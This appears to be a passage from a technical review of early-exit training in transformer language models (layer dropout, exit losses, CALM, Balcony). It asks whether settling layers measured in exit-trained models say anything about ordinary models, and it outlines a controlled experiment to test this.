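In joint training, a shared head has to serve exits whose gradients may conflict. In *BITSKIP*, Bhuvaneswaran and Liu (2025) blame this conflict for the failure of a small language model that combined exit losses, a shared head and layer dropout. The model had 12 layers, and its main weights could take only three values. Its perplexity was 216 at the last layer but 12,418 one layer earlier.

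Conflict in the shared head is probably not the whole explanation. Perplexity at each of the first six exits was above 58,000, worse than the 50,257 from assigning every token equal probability. An exit that learned only how common each token is would do much better. The first exit also had about 7 per cent of the total weight on prediction losses, a larger share than a mid-depth exit gets in LayerSkip. The exit losses seem to have barely helped these exits, and the experiment does not show why.

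Bhuvaneswaran and Liu turned on the exit losses and the layer dropout together, so their experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. They also used a small dataset, and the model reached its best validation score after 1,800 steps. They suspect that larger models would do better.

### Dropping layers without an exit loss

*Don't Drop Dropout* isolates the third ingredient in language models with 271 million to 8.2 billion parameters. The researchers trained them only on the last layer's prediction and skipped whole layers at random for each sequence of text. In their preferred setup, the chance of skipping layer $l$ at step $t$ was

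$$p_{l,t} = p_{\max}\,\frac{l}{L-1}\left(1-\frac{t}{T-1}\right)$$

with the layers numbered from 0. The rate rises with depth and fades to zero by the end of training, whereas LayerSkip increases it over time when training from scratch. When a layer with rate $p$ does run, the researchers divide its update by $1-p$, so the average update stays the same. This scaling let them use the same learning rate for most dropout rates, which avoids the confound in LayerSkip's ablation.

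The largest models with an ordinary counterpart had 30 and 40 layers. Converted from loss to perplexity, their results were as follows, with the ordinary model on the left of each arrow:

| Model | $p_{\max}$ | Exit three quarters of the way up | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8B | 0.6 | 51.6 → 10.3 | 6.35 → 6.27 |
| 3.9B | 0.8 | 46.2 → 8.5 | 5.65 → 5.73 |

Training with layer dropout greatly improved results at the early exits but hardly changed them at the last layer. In the smaller models, leaving out just the last layer significantly raised an ordinary model's loss. With layer dropout, the loss stayed steady when the model exited a few layers early, and it was lower than the ordinary model's at every exit.

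With rates this high, layer dropout can itself act like an occasional exit loss. At the start of training, the chance that the 3.9B model skipped all of its top ten layers was

$$0.8^{10} \times \frac{30 \times 31 \times \cdots \times 39}{39^{10}} \approx 0.03$$

For about 3 per cent of sequences, the output head read the state after layer 30 directly, and the final loss trained the head to predict from that state. This became rarer as the dropout rates fell, averaging about 0.3 per cent of sequences over the whole run. Many other sequences skipped most of the top layers. Such long skips almost never happened at the much lower rates LayerSkip used, so high-rate dropout overlaps with exit losses more than LayerSkip's dropout does.

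### Why the pattern of skipping matters

Among patterns that saved the same amount of training computation, dropping only every other layer best prepared the network for skipping layers scattered through it, but it did not improve early exit.

The difference probably depends on which states the head receives in training. The three smallest models have 13, 17 and 23 layers, and the alternating pattern always keeps the last layer in each, so the head never receives a state without that layer's update. When the skipping rate rises with depth, the top layers are missing most often, and the head regularly receives states from lower layers. A general tolerance for missing layers is therefore not enough for early exit.

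Models whose layer dropout rate gradually fell to zero during training still did much better at early exits than ordinary models. They also did as well as, and sometimes better than, models trained with a constant dropout rate and the same amount of computation. Dropping layers early in training therefore had a lasting effect, even though the final part of training used nearly the full network.

It is less clear how long the effect would last. The dropout rate reached zero only at the final step, so the models had no long period of ordinary training afterwards. The exit tests also used models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, far fewer than many current models see, and the researchers did not measure how the benefit changes with longer training. Training length matters because the middle layers in LayerSkip's ablation became harder to read as the amount of training text grew, and dropout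 reduced that effect but did not remove it.

### Training new exits on frozen models

Layer dropout might improve early exits only by making the states easier for the original head to decode. To check this, the researchers froze their models and trained new exits with Balcony, a method for adding exits to a finished language model (Jamialahmadi, Kavehzadeh and colleagues, 2025).

Balcony adds one new transformer layer and a normalisation at each exit. The original layers and output head stay frozen. Each new layer starts as a copy of the model's last layer and learns to match the full model's predicted probabilities:

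$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{j \in E} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{full}} \,\|\, p_j\big)$$

Here $E$ is the set of exits and $p_j$ is the prediction at exit $j$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is zero when the two predictions are identical and grows as they differ more. Because the original layers are frozen, the exits cannot interfere with the full model or with one another.

Jamialahmadi and colleagues compared Balcony with LayerSkip on Llama 3 8B, using the average score on five tests of knowledge and language:

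| Parameters in use, without embeddings | Balcony, frozen model | LayerSkip, exit-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 6.9B (full model) | 74.3 | 73.2 |
| 4.7B | 71.6 | 68.5 |
| 4.4B | 69.9 | 66.7 |
| 3.4B | 63.2 | 56.3 |

The intermediate states of an ordinary model therefore contain much of what a single trained layer needs to make a good prediction. The new layer does computation of its own, so the model may not have settled on that prediction by the intermediate layer. The two methods also used different training text and different targets, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of freezing.

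*Don't Drop Dropout* trained Balcony exits on frozen models and found that the models trained with layer dropout still had lower exit losses than those trained without it. This held at all three sizes tested, from about 270 to 906 million parameters, and higher dropout rates gave better exits.

The exits of the two models still perform differently after a new transformer layer is trained at layer 10 of each. This suggests that the lower layers of the dropout model compute more of what is needed to predict the next token, or at least leave less for the new layer to compute. If layer dropout had changed only the format of the states, the ordinary model would have the same information at layer 10, but in an arrangement that its output head could not read. A new transformer layer can learn to rearrange that information, so the two exits should have performed about equally well after training.

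This evidence is only suggestive. One layer may be too small to translate an ordinary model's states completely, or it may not have been trained for long enough. Balcony usually starts the exit layer as a copy of the model's last layer, which could also favour the dropout models. Their last layer has often received states directly from much lower layers, so a copy of it should be better suited to being an exit there. A stronger test would be to train larger exits from random weights until they stopped improving.

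There is similar evidence for exit losses. According to *Don't Drop Dropout*, Jamialahmadi and colleagues found that exits performed better when they trained the Balcony layers with the model from the start than when they added them afterwards. Both sets of exits had the same design, so changes in the layers below may explain part of the gain. But the exits trained from the start also had much more training. The 1B model was trained from scratch on 384 billion tokens, while the exits added to a frozen model of that size were trained on only 15.7 billion.

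## Can results from exit-trained models count as evidence about ordinary transformers?

The answer depends on what someone wants to conclude. Suppose that in an exit-trained model with 24 layers, "cup" ranks first from layer 2 onwards. This might suggest that two layers are enough to produce the answer, that ordinary models also have it by layer 2, that "cup" needs less computation than other tokens, or that "cup" is one of the easy tokens in an ordinary model too. Each of these claims needs different evidence:

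| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Training can make a transformer answer early | An exit-trained model whose early predictions are good |
| Ordinary models already hold the answer early | Readings from an ordinary model, with a probe too simple to compute the answer itself, and a check that the model uses what the probe finds |
| Some tokens need less computation than others | Better results when the number of layers varies by token than when every token gets the same average number |
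| The same tokens are easy in both kinds of model | Settling layers for the same tokens in an ordinary and an exit-trained model |

Early settling alone does not show that a token needs little computation. Half of the tokens might appear to settle at layer 6 and the other half at layer 18 only because the probe works better on some kinds of token than others. If the two halves really do need different amounts of computation, giving 6 layers to one and 18 to the other should work better than giving 12 to every token.

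### How CALM trains its exits

*Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (Schuster, Fisch and colleagues, 2022) introduces CALM, a method that lets different generated tokens exit at different layers. The experiments use T5, a transformer with an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output. The main model has eight encoder layers and eight decoder layers, with exits only in the decoder.

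They fine-tuned T5 separately for three tasks: summarising news articles, translating English into French, and answering questions about a passage. Every decoder layer had an exit loss, and all the exits shared one head. The loss weights rose linearly with depth, as in aligned training, so the first exit had 2.8 per cent of the total weight and the last had 22 per cent.

Schuster and colleagues' method is closer to mixed training than to joint training, because T5 had already been trained in the ordinary way on general text. But the model learned each of the three tasks with the exit losses. They report that these losses mostly preserved the full model's performance compared with regular training. All their counts of layers per token come from exit-trained models.

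The most successful exit rule looks at the gap between the two highest probabilities. If "cup" has a probability of 0.7 and "pot" has 0.1, the gap is 0.6, and the token exits if this reaches a threshold. To choose the threshold, Schuster and colleagues set a limit $\delta$ on how far early exits may change the text:

$$\Pr\big(\mathbb{E}[D(Y_{\text{early}},\, Y_{\text{full}})] \le \delta\big) \ge 0.95$$

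Here $D$ measures the difference between two texts on a scale from 0 to 1, $Y_{\text{early}}$ is the text written with early exits, and $Y_{\text{full}}$ is the text the same model writes with all its layers. A second version instead limits how much larger the error of $Y_{\text{early}}$ can be than the error of $Y_{\text{full}}$ when both are compared with human-written references.

The procedure starts with the strictest threshold and lowers it step by step. At each step, it tests whether the average difference $\hat{E}$ on $n$ examples is low enough to satisfy the limit. A simple version of this test computes

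$$p = e^{-2n\,\max(0,\ \delta-\hat{E})^2}$$

and accepts the threshold if $p$ is at most 0.05. With 1,000 examples and $\delta = 0.1$, an average difference of 0.05 gives a $p$ of 0.007, so the threshold passes. A difference of 0.07 gives 0.17, so the procedure stops and keeps the previous threshold. Schuster and colleagues used a slightly more powerful version of the test.

The guarantee limits how much early exit can change an exit-trained model's text, compared with the same model's output without early exit. It does not involve an ordinary model.

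### How many layers CALM used

Schuster and colleagues also tried an ideal rule that stops each token at its first-match layer. The table compares this rule with the one based on the probability gap, showing the average number of decoder layers used per token, out of eight.

| Task | Ideal rule | Text changes by at most 0.1 | Text changes by at most 0.25 | Error rises by at most 0.02 | Error rises by at most 0.05 |
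|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 1.5 | 5.73 | 2.62 | 3.75 | 1.73 |
| Translation | 1.3 | 3.35 | 1.76 | 3.19 | 1.96 |
| Questions about a passage | 1.2 | 1.65 | 1.03 | 1.65 | 1.65 |

With the ideal rule, the summaries scored 38.24 for overlap with reference summaries, compared with 38.32 for the full model. The rule used an average of 1.53 layers per token on this task. Since every token uses at least one layer, at least 47 per cent of tokens must have matched the final prediction after the first layer. By the same reasoning, the share was at least about 70 per cent in translation and 80 per cent in question answering.

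These results strongly support the claim that training can make a transformer answer early, at least in a small model. But *Accelerating Large Language Model Inference via Early-Exiting Algorithms* (2025) reports that T5-large's quality dropped notably when every token used only a few of the lowest layers. With early exit, T5-large also generated abnormally long sentences and took longer than without it. In Schuster and colleagues' own 12-layer model, question answering failed completely when every token used only one or two decoder layers.

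CALM also provides some evidence that tokens differ in how many layers they need. In the 12-layer model, exit rules based on the probability gap or a small trained classifier often did better than giving every token the same number of layers. But in the eight-layer model, a rule based on the similarity of successive hidden states often did worse than a fixed depth, so the benefit depends on how well the rule identifies tokens that are ready to exit.

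Using fewer layers sometimes took more computation. For summaries with a limit of 0.1, the gap rule used 5.73 layers but more than twice as many arithmetic operations as the full model, because it scored 32,128 vocabulary entries at each exit it checked. It still ran 1.41 times as fast as the full model, partly because the next layer could start while the head was computing the scores.

The encoder is another reason for caution. All eight encoder layers process the article before the decoder generates anything, and the first decoder layer can use their output. Answering after 1.53 decoder layers is therefore less remarkable than answering after 1.53 layers of a model like Llama, which processes the prompt and generates the answer in the same stack.

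CALM provides no direct evidence that ordinary models have the answer by an early layer, or that the same tokens are easy for ordinary and exit-trained models. Shan and colleagues found an average first-match layer of 4.92 for English to German in an ordinary translation model with six decoder layers. That is 82 per cent of the depth, compared with 16 per cent in CALM's translation model. The models and languages differ, so this contrast does not measure the effect of exit losses, but it is a good reason not to apply CALM's layer counts to ordinary models.

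### The case for transfer

Final predictions often appear before the last layer in ordinary models too, so exit losses may only strengthen an existing tendency. Ordinary hidden states can also be used to detect when the top token has settled. Lioubashevski and Schlank trained a simple classifier to do this in an ordinary GPT-2 XL. On 100 news texts, stopping at that point gave a better balance between accuracy and layers used than CALM's gap and similarity rules. However, they still computed the higher layers for each token, so no later token was computed from missing or copied states.

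Early agreement in ordinary models is limited and often hard to exploit for individual tokens. In *Dynamic layer selection in decoder-only transformers*, Glavas, Chataoui and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned OPT-1.3B, a 24-layer language model, to follow instructions without exit losses. They added small linear controllers to select which layers to skip for each token, and trained them together with the model. The controllers worked just as well when they received a constant input instead of the token's hidden state, so adapting to each token brought no measurable benefit.

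This does not prove that every token needs the same amount of computation. Glavas and colleagues conclude that the hidden states are too complex for such simple controllers. CALM's classifier was also linear, yet it helped save layers, but it decided when to stop rather than which layers to skip. The difference in results would also fit Shan and colleagues' finding that joint training makes it easier to detect when a prediction is ready.

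Glavas and colleagues found more promising results for whole responses. They generated each response with the full model and with versions that used 4, 8 or 12 evenly spaced layers. An oracle with advance access to all the scores could match the full model's average score using an average of only 5.6 of the 24 layers.

This result probably exaggerates how little computation the responses needed, because the oracle also benefits from random variation in scores. If one version scores 0.2 and 0.4 on two prompts and another scores 0.4 and 0.2, both average 0.3, but choosing the better response each time gives an average of 0.4. Even when the compute budget allowed the full model for every prompt, the oracle chose a reduced version for more than 68 per cent of them. If all four versions were equally good and their scores varied at random, it would choose a reduced one 75 per cent of the time.

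A second reason to think these results transfer to ordinary transformers is that Kubaty and colleagues found that mixed training ends in the same basin as ordinary training. CALM also started from an ordinarily trained model, so its layers may have stayed fairly close to their original state.

But a model that is close to the ordinary solution in this sense can have similar final predictions and still differ greatly in its early ones, which are the predictions in question. Kubaty and colleagues found large changes at the early exits of their vision transformers, though they tested for a shared basin in a different model, a small ResNet.

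### The case against transfer

The main objection is that this evidence is circular. CALM's loss rewards correct predictions at the first layer, so finding correct predictions there cannot show that a model trained without that loss would also make them.

Exit losses reward early answers, so results from exit-trained models cannot show that ordinary models hold the answer early. This objection is weaker for claims about differences between tokens. CALM's exit weights are the same for every token, so the loss doesn't specify which tokens should settle first. Some tokens still went through all eight layers, even though the loss rewarded an early answer for every token.

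However, an exit loss affects some tokens more than others. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the correct token's score has size $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the exit gives that token. This is 0.1 when $p$ is 0.9 and 0.9 when $p$ is 0.1, so the gradient is largest for tokens that the exit predicts badly. Common tokens also contribute more terms to the total loss. Either effect could change which tokens settle first.

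Another objection is that joint training can reach a different solution, as it did in Kubaty and colleagues' ResNet, but different solutions can still agree on which inputs are easy. Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, measured settling layers in ordinary image classifiers by taking a vote at each layer among the classes of the 30 training images with the most similar hidden states. They trained hundreds of networks on four datasets, with three architectures and different random starting weights. Images that settled early in one network tended to settle early in others. The agreement was stronger between two convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and VGG-16, than between VGG-16 and a fully connected network.

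All of these networks were trained without exit losses, so the agreement might not extend to exit-trained models. Baldock and colleagues also showed that changing how a network is trained can shift where predictions form. They trained VGG-16 to distinguish horses from deer with very small, almost noise-free training steps and a loss that gives no further training signal once an answer is correct. Together, these changes made the classes separate only in the last layers, but neither change did this alone. Accuracy also fell from 87.6 to 69.5 per cent, so part of the shift could be due to the classifier being worse.

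### Earlier on average, but in a different order

Suppose that researchers measure the settling layers of the same five tokens in an ordinary model and an exit-trained one:

| Token | Ordinary model | Exit-trained model | Rank in ordinary | Rank in exit-trained | Difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 22 | 14 | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| C | 24 | 8 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 26 | 20 | 4 | 5 | −1 |
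| E | 28 | 10 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The mean settling layer falls from 24 to 11.6, and every token settles earlier. The order changes too. E settles last in the ordinary model but before B and D in the exit-trained one. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well the two orders agree:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 10}{5 \times 24} = 0.5$$

Here $d_i$ is a token's difference in rank and $n$ is the number of tokens. The value is 1 when the orders are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

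The mean settling layer contains no information about whether the two models agree on which tokens are easy. If the five tokens settled at layers 6, 8, 10, 14 and 20 in the exit-trained model, the correlation would be 1. If they settled at 20, 14, 10, 8 and 6, it would be −1, but the mean would be 11.6 in both cases. A study that reports only averages can show that exit losses make predictions settle earlier, but not that the same tokens are easy in both models.

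Five tokens are also far too few to establish a correlation of 0.5. Of the 120 possible orders, 27 would give a value at least that high, so it would happen by chance more than a fifth of the time. Even with thousands of tokens, the value would need to be compared with the correlation between two ordinary models with different starting weights. If that correlation were 0.55, then 0.5 would mean that exit losses hardly changed the order, but if it were 0.95, then 0.5 would mean a substantial change.

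Studies of real models offer some hints that beginnings are difficult for both exit-trained and ordinary transformers. Schuster and colleagues noticed that CALM often used more layers at the start of a sentence or for a verb. In ordinary Llama 2, Shan and colleagues found that the first piece of a word tended to match the final prediction at a later layer than the remaining pieces. In one short translation by their jointly trained Llama 2, the first four tokens needed all 32 layers, while the other eight tokens needed about 8 layers on average. These are broad patterns and a single example, and none of them compares the same tokens across the two kinds of model.

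The order can also depend on the probe. Shan and colleagues used the model's own output head and found that nouns in Llama 2 translations first matched at layer 19.8 on average, determiners such as "the" at 25.7, and punctuation at 26.8. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* used the tuned lens on two other ordinary models and found that determiners came well before nouns.

The texts and models differ, but the difference in probes could explain much of the contrast. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* reports that the logit lens mostly ranks rare tokens first in the early layers, whereas the tuned lens mostly ranks common ones first. The logit lens would therefore rarely show a common token such as "the" settling in those layers.

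### What a fair test would require

A fair test would be to train two copies of the same model on the same text, in the same order and for the same number of steps. Only one copy would have exit losses, and neither would have layer dropout. Repeating this with several sets of starting weights would show how well two ordinary models agree with each other, the baseline for comparing an ordinary model with an exit-trained one.

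The two models should also make equally good final predictions, because a weaker final prediction can be easier for the lower layers to match. The same amount of training may not make the models equally good, so researchers would need to compare them twice, once after equal training and once when their final losses are equal. If the exit-trained model's predictions settled at earlier layers in both comparisons, neither extra training nor weaker final predictions could easily explain the difference.

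Both models would then process the same fixed text. If each generated its own, the texts would soon diverge and there would be no matching tokens to compare. Even on a fixed text, one model may finally predict "cup" and the other "pot", so their settling layers would refer to different answers. The main analysis should therefore use positions where the final predictions agree. These are probably easier than average, so the researchers should also report how many positions they excluded.

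Researchers would fit the same type of probe to each layer of the exit-trained and ordinary models, using the same text and number of training steps. Also reporting logit lens results, which favour the exit-trained model, would show how much of the apparent shift comes from a change in format.

If the researchers had a settling layer for every token in both models, they could report the average shift separately from the rank correlation. They should also calculate the correlation within groups of similar tokens, such as nouns of similar frequency. Otherwise, the correlation might be high only because word endings settle before word beginnings in both models, even if the order within each group is unrelated.

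Csordás and colleagues fitted linear maps between the hidden states of ordinary models with different numbers of layers and found that layers at the same relative depth matched best. Such maps could help explain a shift between the paired models by showing whether layer 8 of the exit-trained model resembles layer 16 of the ordinary one. If it does, exit losses may have moved much the same computation to lower layers. If no layer matches well, the exit-trained model may reach its answers in a different way.

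Finally, the test would need interventions on the late layers to check whether tokens that settle early depend less on them. Setting all the later updates to zero would not be an independent check, because it would only reproduce the logit lens. Replacing each update with its average over many tokens would not be one either, because it would only reproduce the logit lens with a fixed vector added.

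More informative interventions would skip one late layer at a time or stop the late layers from bringing in information from other positions. Researchers could also insert a hidden state from a different prompt at the settling layer and see whether the final answer follows it. If these changes altered the answers for late-settling tokens but not early-settling ones, this would be good evidence that the tokens differ in how much computation they need.

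No published study seems to have run this test as of December 2026. Shan and colleagues came closest by comparing first-match layers with and without joint training, but they reported only averages for each task. *Don't Drop Dropout* fitted the same kind of exit to models trained with and without layer dropout, but it compared average losses and deferred token-dependent exits to future work.

Wei and colleagues gave ordinary Llama 3 8B an early-exit suitability score of 0.46 and its LayerSkip version a score of 0.54. That difference is larger than the one between Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, so an exit-trained version can be a poor guide to the ordinary model it came from. But the score is an average for the whole model, based on the model's own head, so it cannot show whether the same tokens are easy in both versions.
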